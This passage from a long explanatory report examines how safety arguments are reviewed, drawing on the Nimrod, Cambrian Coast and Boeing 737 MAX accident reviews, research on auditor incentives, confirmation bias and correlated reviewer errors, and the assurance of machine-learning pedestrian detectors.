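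Diemert and Weber studied methods that calculate how much confidence a whole safety argument deserves. In one of them, a user assigns a probability to each item of evidence and describes how strongly each claim depends on the ones below it. A program then calculates the confidence in the top claim. According to a practitioner survey they cite, the extra effort is a key barrier to using such methods.

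They estimate that an argument with about 350 elements would take 13 hours with their own method, 14 with the probability method and 26 with a third. These figures come from a model rather than from observing people at work, and they assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step in the argument. A reviewer could confirm in five minutes that someone approved a document, but would need far longer to decide whether the brake's 139,526 test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see. Even 13 hours would take up most of the one- or two-day visit that Lundteigen describes as typical in the process industries.

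Experts also disagree about whether numerical estimates of confidence are meaningful. In a footnote to the primer by Holloway and Wasson, Holloway writes that a mathematical theory of confidence may one day exist, but that probability is not that theory.

At least one company has used both approaches. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company, which makes operating systems for cars and other machines, wrote the same argument twice. It drew a GSN diagram because outside auditors expect and accept them, and built a probability model to convince its own safety engineers. The model let the engineers express doubt and give some parts of the argument more weight than others. For example, they were sure the team had been trained but unsure how good the training was. An auditor who saw only a standard GSN diagram could easily miss that difference. BlackBerry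 QNX has since extended its GSN diagrams with a method that builds confidence by eliminating doubts one at a time.

### The missing evidence that safety cases work

All these procedures assume that a better argument leads to a safer product. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warned in *Safety Cases* (2021) that the evidence for this is weak. The warning carries some weight because all three work at the University of York, where GSN originated.

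Researchers found almost no serious studies of whether the time and money that companies spend on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. The main study relied on interviews and earlier literature, and other support for safety cases came from accounts of successful large projects. Critics have proposed a credible alternative in which regulators write detailed rules for each industry and check that companies follow them. Some also argue that a team trying to show that its product is safe will tend to overlook signs that it isn't.

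Habli and colleagues worry that industry could adopt new methods that have no effect or reduce safety without anyone noticing. They do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Most other safety activities also lack evidence that they work, because accidents are rare and no company wants to pay for the same work twice so that researchers can compare the results.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying the software in an aircraft: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log, and the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first assess how well the engineers understood how a software failure could cause a hazard, then count safety incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument might make very little difference for conventional wheel brakes but could reduce incidents for software that taxis an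 aircraft without a pilot.

This is only a hypothesis, but it resembles existing guidance. British defence guidance calls for a more extensive argument, more evidence and more independence as the problem and solution become less familiar. Under IEC 61508, new technology is likewise a reason to choose a more independent assessor. If the hypothesis is right, careful review of the argument matters most for products such as the pedestrian brake, with which engineers have the least experience.

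Such a study would be expensive, and Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would pay for it. They consider case studies inside companies more practical. Experiments on the review itself would be cheaper, since they need only volunteers and some safety arguments. Graydon proposes one in which some volunteers look for both formal and informal fallacies while others look only for informal ones. The researchers would compare how long the two groups take and count the formal fallacies that people miss.

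## What have accidents revealed about independent review?

Researchers have run few experiments on safety reviews, but accident investigators have reconstructed several real ones. They can often establish what the reviewers received, what they questioned and why they accepted the answer. In the three cases below, a dangerous design got past people whose job included checking it. Two of the reviews came close to catching the danger. In one, the fatal hazard was already on a list, and in the other, an assessor asked a good question but accepted an inadequate answer.

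### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not fight a fire.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, was the best chance to find that danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company,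 was the independent adviser.

The safety case presented the aircraft as safe, but BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap, and Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot pipe, was in both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and, according to Haddon-Cave, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ had never clarified its role and sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting. It could have learned about the open hazards from the reports, but it signed off the work without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalls that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session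 on a warm afternoon".

The project team did no better. It did not read the reports carefully, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. It then judged the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

QinetiQ was a separate company, so this review would have looked reasonably independent on an organisation chart. A reader needed no expertise in aircraft fires to notice how many hazards were still open. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into paperwork. He concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. That seems likely, provided someone had then paid for the repairs or grounded the aircraft.

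Haddon-Cave also criticises military safety cases more generally. Audits tended to examine process rather than substance, and the engineers and crews who knew the aircraft best had little say. At the Nimrod's home base, very few people knew the safety case existed. He points out that the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints. A former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

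According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations and agreed to set up an independent Military Airworthiness Authority. Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases and call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety.

### The Cambrian Coast line

On the evening of 19 October 2017, a signalling computer in Wales restarted automatically and lost seven temporary speed limits, each of which gave people at a level crossing enough time to see an approaching train. The next morning, a train ran at about 80 km/h where the limit should have been 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported the fault, which three earlier drivers on the same line had not done.

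*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how this happened. The computer that sends speed limits to trains kept temporary limits in memory that a restart erases. A separate system, GEST, stored a copy and was supposed to reload it. The complete system had to meet SIL 4, but GEST's designers had aimed only for SIL 2. To make up the difference, the supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on a signaller to compare the limits on a screen with a printed list after each restart, before letting trains run.

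This check could work only if the screen showed what the other computer actually held. But one piece of GEST's software both reloaded the limits and updated the screen. When it failed, probably because of a corrupted database, the limits disappeared but the screen still showed the old ones in green, so the signallers could not see that anything was wrong.

The safety argument for GEST relied on the version for a French high-speed line. Ansaldo STS wrote that the French version met its safety requirements and that the changes for Wales did not affect this. The track owner, Network Rail, countersigned the statement. Neither company mentioned that the French design was unfinished.

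Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, spotted part of the problem. It had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the French version, so it asked for one in an observation of its most serious category. Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because the French railway, SNCF, had not required one. Instead, it sent SNCF's comments on a document about the entire French system. Five of the comments concerned GEST, and the French project had closed them all. The assessor accepted this as evidence of an independent assessment and closed its observation.

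The French project later moved its temporary speed limits to memory that survives a restart, so that track maintenance staff would not have to check the limits for the signallers after every restart. This also happened to remove the danger, but only in France. The assessor and Network Rail did not know about the change.

The assessor was only one of several people and organisations that could have found the flaw.

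| Check | Why it missed the flaw |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis by Ansaldo STS | It considered a wrong display, but not that one software failure could cause both the wrong display and the missing limits |
| Written requirements | They never stated that the screen needed a separate data path, and the programmers in Spain were probably unaware of this |
| Validation tests | The relevant test did not cover this kind of software failure |
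| SNCF's review | It covered the French system before the design was final |
| Independent safety assessor | It relied on SNCF's review, and its remit did not include a critical assessment of GEST's requirements |
| Network Rail | It reviewed the requirements, but probably lacked the experience to do so rigorously |
| Notified body, which checked compliance with European rail rules | The rules did not require it to examine GEST in detail |

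According to RAIB, Network Rail's review panel might have asked for more evidence if the assessor had left its observation open, and a rigorous safety case for GEST itself would "probably" have exposed the flaw. Hitachi, which took over Ansaldo STS, says that such a safety case was impossible because GEST ran on commercial hardware and software. RAIB was not persuaded that the documents used instead were adequate.

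RAIB reminds assessors to find out how thorough another body's review was, and what stage of the project it covered, before accepting its conclusions. The Cambrian assessor's company says it has since changed its procedures to check more systematically whether a project has written down the assumptions behind its safety argument. The rail regulator did not close the recommendation for a technical fix until March 2024 (Stewart, 2024, *RAIB Report*).

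### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators suspected a new automated function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, they believed that a faulty sensor on each aircraft had wrongly indicated that it was about to stall. The first two safety issues listed in FAA (2021) are that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could repeat its command after resetting.

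Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX complied with a long list of regulations, and reviewers had no single safety case to read. Some of Boeing's own employees made findings on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined how this worked. The review team included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and it spent two weeks on Boeing's compliance documents.

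Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre, then modified it to also work at low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, asks in a covering letter whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the team found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to properly assess how Boeing proposed to certify it.

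The team found fault with both Boeing and the FAA. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports the team's finding that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes the team's finding that the FAA had assigned "an inadequate number" of specialists to the new design. The team also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

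The Joint Authorities Technical Review took no position on whether delegation is a good idea, although AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as "effectively auditing its own design". The review recommended looking at whether the process could be less bureaucratic, so that important information reaches the people who need it.

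The rules also limited what the reviewers had to look at. The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show that the changed parts, and anything the changes affected, complied with the regulations, but nobody had to reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked well for separate changes but poorly for the combined effect of many changes, interactions between systems and the way pilots respond. Members of the team recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew.

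Carmakers face a similar problem when they put an existing braking system into a new model. The changes to the camera, software and brake pedal may each look harmless in the impact analysis, but a driver has to cope with all of them at once.

### Probative blindness

The signallers in Wales followed their instructions exactly, and the result gave them false reassurance. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) calls this kind of problem probative blindness. A safety activity is probatively blind if it makes people more confident than its ability to reveal real problems justifies.

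They call a specific activity blind if people carry it out intending or believing that it will provide new information about safety, but the organisation's beliefs about safety do not change as a result. The term describes one particular use of a method, so a checklist can be blind in one project and useful in another.

For the last part of the definition, Rae and Alexander look at whether the activity could have changed anyone's mind, because even a thorough review of a safe aircraft would leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. The signallers' check could catch some errors but not this one, because the failure that erased the limits also left the screen unchanged. The Nimrod handover meeting was not much better, because people who had not read the reports lacked the knowledge to challenge a presentation about them.

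Rae and Alexander distinguish probative blindness from safety work that nobody did. QinetiQ's failure to read the reports belongs in the second group, as does much of the FAA's limited involvement with MCAS. The remedy for unread reports is to have someone read them, but repeating a blind check only makes people more confident. Signallers could have compared the screen with the printed list ten times and got the same wrong answer.

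### Why the reviewers missed the flaws

None of these reviews was simply careless from start to finish, and some of the same weaknesses appear in more than one of them.

Reviewers worked from documents far removed from the system itself. The Cambrian assessor closed its most serious observation because of comments on a document about a French system that contained an unfinished version of the software. Haddon-Cave complains of consultants who wrote military safety cases without ever visiting the type of aircraft. More testing would not necessarily have solved this. RAIB notes that engineers can't test every combination of conditions in complex software, and Hitachi had to reverse-engineer GEST to work out how it failed. The missing step was an analysis of what would happen if one part of the software stopped working.

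The flaws in GEST and the 737 MAX involved interactions between parts, and no reviewer had the job of examining all those parts together. Each review had a narrow scope, often for a sensible reason. A body that checks whether trains can cross borders has little reason to examine a signaller's screen in Wales, and reassessing every unchanged part of an airliner would take years.

In all three projects, people also trusted an earlier success too much. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, SNCF had reviewed GEST, and the 737 had been in service for half a century. A good record is evidence, and a reviewer who ignored it would waste a lot of effort, but it doesn't cover a new feature, a changed use or a hazard that nobody has looked at.

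The evidence on late appointment is weaker. It fits the Nimrod, where the safety case came decades after the design and the team never properly appointed its adviser. On the Cambrian project, however, the assessor had duties from the early stages but closed its observation too soon, before the French design was final. On the 737 MAX, MCAS changed during development and the FAA did not keep up. Early appointment therefore helps only if the reviewer looks again when the design changes.

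### Flaws that never reach an accident report

These cases can't show what share of dangerous flaws reviewers catch, because accident reports contain only the failures. When a reviewer finds a flaw and the team fixes it, there is no accident to investigate and usually no public record.

Accident reports alone can't show what share of dangerous flaws reviewers catch. Suppose an industry has three accidents, each caused by a different flaw that its reviewers missed, and the reviewers caught every other dangerous flaw. They caught 99% if there were 300 flaws in total, but only half if there were six, and the accident reports would be the same in both cases.

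Even this assumes that every missed flaw causes an accident, and many do not. The Cambrian system went into full service in March 2011 and ran for more than six years, with dozens of restarts, before the speed limits disappeared in 2017. It might have run for another ten years without losing them. Other systems probably contain flaws that reviewers missed but that will never hurt anyone, and no accident report will record those either.

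The cases also don't prove that weaknesses in these reviews caused the accidents. Assessors may often rely on someone else's review without harm, and investigators have no reason to look at those projects. In his letter for the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Hart credits the FAA's certification process with a major part in an exemplary safety record, with about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years. Review is only one of the reasons for that record, and the record doesn't excuse what happened with MCAS, but judging the process from two crashes alone would give a badly distorted picture.

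Hindsight adds to the problem because, once investigators know which component failed, the one relevant comment among hundreds looks like an obvious warning. Rae and Alexander point out that beliefs which seem unreasonable after an accident were probably rational to people who did not know it was coming. Their own study has a similar limit because they chose four major accidents in which, according to published accounts, beliefs about safety had played a significant part. Studying such cases is a good way to learn what probative blindness looks like, but not to estimate how common it is.

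Assessors' files would be better evidence than accidents. Lloyd's Register Rail graded its observations by seriousness and recorded how it closed them. Researchers could collect such records from many projects, including those without accidents, and count how often a serious observation led to a design change and how often it led only to another document.

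## Does a more independent reviewer find more?

Most of the standards call for a more independent reviewer as the danger rises, presumably because such a reviewer should find more flaws. A direct test would be to give the same safety cases to in-house and outside reviewers and count the flaws each group finds. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the evidence must come from related fields.

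An independent reviewer might find more for three reasons. She may have different incentives, because her boss doesn't need a favourable answer. She may be less committed to the claim, because she didn't write it. She may also know different things. A reviewer can easily have some of these advantages without the others. For example, an engineer in a carmaker's central safety department might have no stake in the argument for the pedestrian brake, yet have learned everything she knows about brakes from the people who wrote that argument.

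### Incentives

The best evidence on incentives comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire an outside firm to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

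But the average plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. So some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

The trial covered 473 plants and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
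| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a rate that covers the work |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of the readings without warning |
| What the fee depends on | Whatever the plant and auditor agree | Nothing in the first year, accuracy in the second |

The colleges also repeated some measurements at plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

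The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less, but the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

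Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accurate auditors began to earn more, which suggests that the extra pay mattered. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, an auditor who hopes the plant will hire him again has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks some of his readings.

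The auditors who filed false reports already worked for outside firms. Using outside firms did not protect the regulator when the plant chose the auditors, paid them and could hire others the next year. A carmaker that hires an outside assessor under ISO 26262 has the same powers.

Safety review probably wouldn't improve by the same amount, because an auditor in Gujarat could measure the true figure, while a safety reviewer who overlooks a flaw usually doesn't know it. With better incentives, QinetiQ might have read the Nimrod reports before signing them off, but incentives can't make a reviewer think of a flaw that hasn't occurred to her.

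Rewarding accuracy would also be difficult. Repeating a pollution measurement is a fairly good way to check it, but two reviewers acting in good faith can disagree widely, as the 2006 study of real safety cases found. A carmaker also has more reason than a polluting plant to want to know about problems, since a dangerous brake can lead to recalls and lawsuits. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other sectors.

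### Commitment to the claim

An honest reviewer with no financial pressure can still want the argument to be right. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She argues that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A safety case starts from the claim that the product is safe, and its writers then collect evidence to support that claim.

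In *NYTimes*, an email discussion among safety engineers about a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) says that a company required to follow a set process doesn't select what to show the regulator or leave out negative evidence. Another participant, Andrew Rae, summarises her further worry that a regulator who reads a safety case adopts the mindset of the people presenting it instead of acting as their adversary.

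Supporters of safety cases disagree about how serious confirmation bias is. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment in both aviation and safety-case proceedings, and the contributor had seen no systematic bias in the assessors. Habli and colleagues reject criticisms that assume companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an untainted safety case.

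Leveson is right that authors who choose their own evidence can more easily fool themselves. A required process reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because engineers still decide which failures to analyse and how to describe a new feature to the regulator. The approval of the 737 MAX shows that such a process can fail too, but it doesn't show that confirmation bias was the cause. Neither side reports how often reviewers wrongly accept a product under each system.

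People are good at inventing theories to explain what they see and much worse at giving them up, according to the psychological research reviewed in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996). In one experiment, clinicians who believed that a test result went with a certain condition struggled to drop the belief even when researchers gave them faked data that contradicted it. In some cases, experts may be more prone to this than lay people.

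Strigini's most useful example is a plant operator who misdiagnoses an emergency. When new readings don't fit the diagnosis, the operator may keep it and blame faulty sensors. A fresh view may come only from someone who did not make the original diagnosis, such as the operator on the next shift.

The operator on the next shift has the same employer and quite possibly the same boss. A reviewer may therefore need little organizational separation to be free of the author's commitment, and even ISO 26262's level I1, which requires only a different person, provides some of that freedom. It is also easy to lose, because people who start from someone else's estimate tend to adjust it too little. A reviewer who begins with the developers' conclusion has already lost some of it, even if she works for a different organization.

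Strigini reports that asking experts for reasons why they might be wrong partly reduces overconfidence. He suspects that asking them only to justify a conclusion increases it, because the conclusion biases how they re-examine the evidence, though he found no study of this. He suggests having them examine each step of the reasoning separately.

Experience alone does little to prevent overconfidence. In one study, engineers predicted how high a test embankment could go before it collapsed. Their answers fell into two clusters, and the true height lay between them, outside the range that either group had been 95% sure of. Weather forecasters judge their own certainty much better, probably because they predict often, soon learn the outcome and know that someone is tracking their accuracy. A safety reviewer may not learn for years, if ever, that she missed something.

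Strigini acknowledges that he drew mainly on authors with a pessimistic view of human judgement, that most of the experiments used lay people, and that the few professions studied varied widely. The evidence supports giving a safety argument to someone who didn't write it, but it doesn't show how many more flaws that person will find.

### Different knowledge

Strigini points out that combining the opinions of experts who share a bias does not remove the bias. A simple mathematical model shows how much this can matter. Eckhardt and Lee developed it in 1985 to describe what happens when separate teams write the same program. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) adapted it to the search for faults in a single program, and the same reasoning applies to the search for flaws in a safety case.

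Suppose a typical reviewer misses a particular flaw with probability θ. An obvious flaw has a θ near 0 and a subtle one has a θ near 1. The average of θ over all the flaws, E[θ], is the share of flaws that one reviewer misses.

Now add a second reviewer with the same kind of background, who works entirely separately. The chance that both miss a particular flaw is θ × θ, or θ². Averaged over all the flaws, the share that both miss is E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives:

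E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both reviewers would miss a flaw if their misses were unrelated. Variance is never negative, so the true probability is always at least this high, and it equals (E[θ])² only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

Suppose half the flaws in a safety case are easy, so that a reviewer misses each with probability θ = 0.1, and half are hard, with θ = 0.9. One reviewer misses half of the flaws on average. Two reviewers both miss 41% of them, which is the 25% they would both miss if every flaw were equally hard to find, plus 0.16, the variance of θ.

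| Number of similar reviewers | Flaws they all miss, if misses were unrelated | Flaws they all miss in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.4% |

Five reviewers find nearly all the easy flaws but still miss 59% of the hard ones. A company that assumed the reviewers' misses were unrelated would expect about 3% of all flaws to remain, but about 30% would.

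The reviewers could also greatly overestimate the share of flaws they had found. If the safety case contained 100 flaws, two reviewers would each find about 50, with 41 in common, so together they would find 59. The capture-recapture method from the 2006 study would then estimate the total at 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, so they would think they had missed two flaws when they had missed 41.

None of this requires the reviewers to talk to each other or share a boss, because the calculation already assumes that they work completely separately. A later survey, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), notes that early users of independently written software mostly took independence to mean that the teams did not communicate. That stops the teams copying each other's mistakes, but a hard problem is still hard for both.

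The result changes if the reviewers find different things difficult. Suppose the second reviewer has the opposite strengths, missing 90% of the flaws that the first finds easy but only 10% of those that the first finds hard. Each reviewer alone still misses half the flaws. But the chance that both miss any given flaw is 0.1 × 0.9, so together they miss 9%, which is fewer than ten reviewers with the same background would miss.

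Real reviewers are unlikely to complement each other so neatly, and nobody has measured θ for the flaws in real safety cases. The example also counts a trivial flaw the same as a fatal one. Littlewood and colleagues (2000) found the same pattern for software when they weighted each fault by how often it makes the program fail.

### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known experiment on shared mistakes used programmers instead of reviewers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a popular method for making software reliable, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote among the programs decides each answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

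Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

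About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. The student who had done the most professional work on similar systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

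This was a small program, written mostly by people with little work experience. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 survey reports that, in the study's data, voting among three of the programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, though some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

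*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. The systems used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per group of three.

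Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, while Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in their students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic. Both explanations could apply to safety reviews. Reviewers of the pedestrian brake all read the same document, so a vague definition of "pedestrian" might mislead them all. If they all trained as mechanical engineers, they might all miss a statistical error. However, these experiments studied people making mistakes rather than missing them, so they can't show how strongly reviewers' misses overlap.

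### The cost of distance

Outside reviewers know the system less well, and keeping people apart can cause errors. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 survey, Boeing decided against independently written software for its 777 airliner because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

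Familiarity also helps a reviewer notice what is missing. Strigini thinks experts find errors largely by recognising signs they have seen before, so they may overlook an unfamiliar kind of flaw. Omissions are especially difficult to spot. An engineer who has worked on ten braking systems may see at once that the hazard analysis leaves out worn brake pads, while an outsider might think the analysis is complete.

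The outsider may still be a good choice. Suppose, in the earlier example, that an outsider misses 90% of the flaws that in-house reviewers find easy and 50% of those they find hard. On her own she misses 70%, compared with 50% for an in-house reviewer. Together, she and an in-house reviewer miss 27%, whereas two in-house reviewers miss 41%. With these invented numbers, a company that could afford only one reviewer should choose the in-house reviewer, and one that already had an in-house reviewer should add the outsider.

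An outside reviewer may not see everything she needs, because she often depends on the developer for it. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day of the visit. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced. A safety assessor usually sees only the tests the developer chose to run and the reports it chose to send, unless she has a right to ask for more, as she does under IEC 61508. That right may matter as much as who employs her.

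If the developer withholds the only report that reveals a flaw, θ for that flaw is close to 1 for every outside reviewer, whatever her training, so hiring five of them would make little difference. An in-house engineer who talks informally with the test team has a better chance of hearing about the flaw, although she may also find it harder to report.

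## Why can a sound-looking argument about a learned component pass review?

A reviewer of ordinary software can check a safety argument against the program itself. If the developers claim that the car reacts when a collision is less than four seconds away, she can find the line of code that compares the time to collision with four seconds. A neural network has no such line for recognizing a pedestrian, so its reviewer depends far more on test results and on the developers' reasons for trusting them.

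The five sub-claims in the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, show where the two jobs differ.

| Sub-claim | Reviewing ordinary code | Reviewing the network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Trace each requirement to the code that implements it | Trace it to images and test targets, because no identifiable part of the network implements it |
| Data | Check a limited set of settings, each with a stated meaning | Judge whether a huge set of images represents the road |
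| Performance | Read the code and measure how much of it the tests ran | Rely almost entirely on test scores |
| Integration | Check that the parts exchange values in the agreed ranges | Do the same, then judge whether a valid-looking output is also correct |
| Monitoring | Check the monitor against a written limit | Judge a second network, which decides what looks unfamiliar |

### What counts as a pedestrian?

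The requirements sub-claim depends on the meaning of "pedestrian", and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls an unambiguous definition of that word an open issue. The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out someone in a wheelchair. The white paper suggests that "person" may be closer to the intent, but that could also include someone sitting in a parked car or a picture of a person on the side of a bus.

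Formal logic doesn't remove the problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a formal specification needs a vocabulary of objects and relations, while the network receives only an array of pixel values. An engineer could write a rule about heads and legs, but someone would still have to define which pixels make up a leg.

Developers therefore replace the concept with something they can measure. An example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires the network to draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. A reviewer can check this requirement exactly, but it doesn't define who counts as a pedestrian. AMLAS calls the difference between what people intend and what they write down a "semantic gap", and warns that even a credible set of requirements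 is very hard to write.

Borg and colleagues, who developed SMIRK, defined pedestrians by example, using eight figures from the simulator's catalogue. The only children are boys, the only road workers are men, and the requirements cover only people who are upright. A reviewer can confirm that all eight figures appear in the data. But because the data match the specification, nothing in the documents would prompt her to notice that girls, wheelchair users and people who have fallen over are missing.

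The way developers score a detection can also mislead. SMIRK's tests count a detection as correct if the predicted box and the true box share at least half of the total area they cover. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) shows that, depending on how the car plans its path, this score may have no direct correlation with safety. A box that cuts off one side of a pedestrian can score well, yet the car might pass too close to her. Conversely, some of SMIRK's "false" detections were real people in boxes of the wrong size, and braking for them would have been right.

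### From risk on the road to errors in an image

A carmaker might start from a tolerable number of deaths per billion kilometres and then have to work out how often the network may miss a pedestrian in a single image. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) complain that ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the target this way but is vague about how, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already done it. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a systematic search for hazards followed by a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. But they don't think anyone can offer a definitive method yet.

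This is hard because systems that meet the same requirement can carry very different risks. SMIRK's network must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, counted image by image. Suppose there is time for five images before braking, and the network needs to recognise the pedestrian in only one of them. If the misses are unrelated, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all five is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000. If the network misses some people every time and others never, the chance is 7%, or about 1 in 14.

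The same gap appears in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from BSI, Britain's national standards body. Hawkins builds an argument for a network that recognises road signs. From a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, he derives a requirement to detect them in 95% of frames within 80 m. A network could meet this requirement by missing each sign in one frame out of 20, which is probably harmless, or by missing one sign in 20 in every frame.

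Hawkins then covers missed signs, false detections and position errors with one combined score, which must be at least 0.90. He says the developers must justify this threshold. A reviewer should insist on seeing that justification, because a combined score can hide a weakness in one of its parts.

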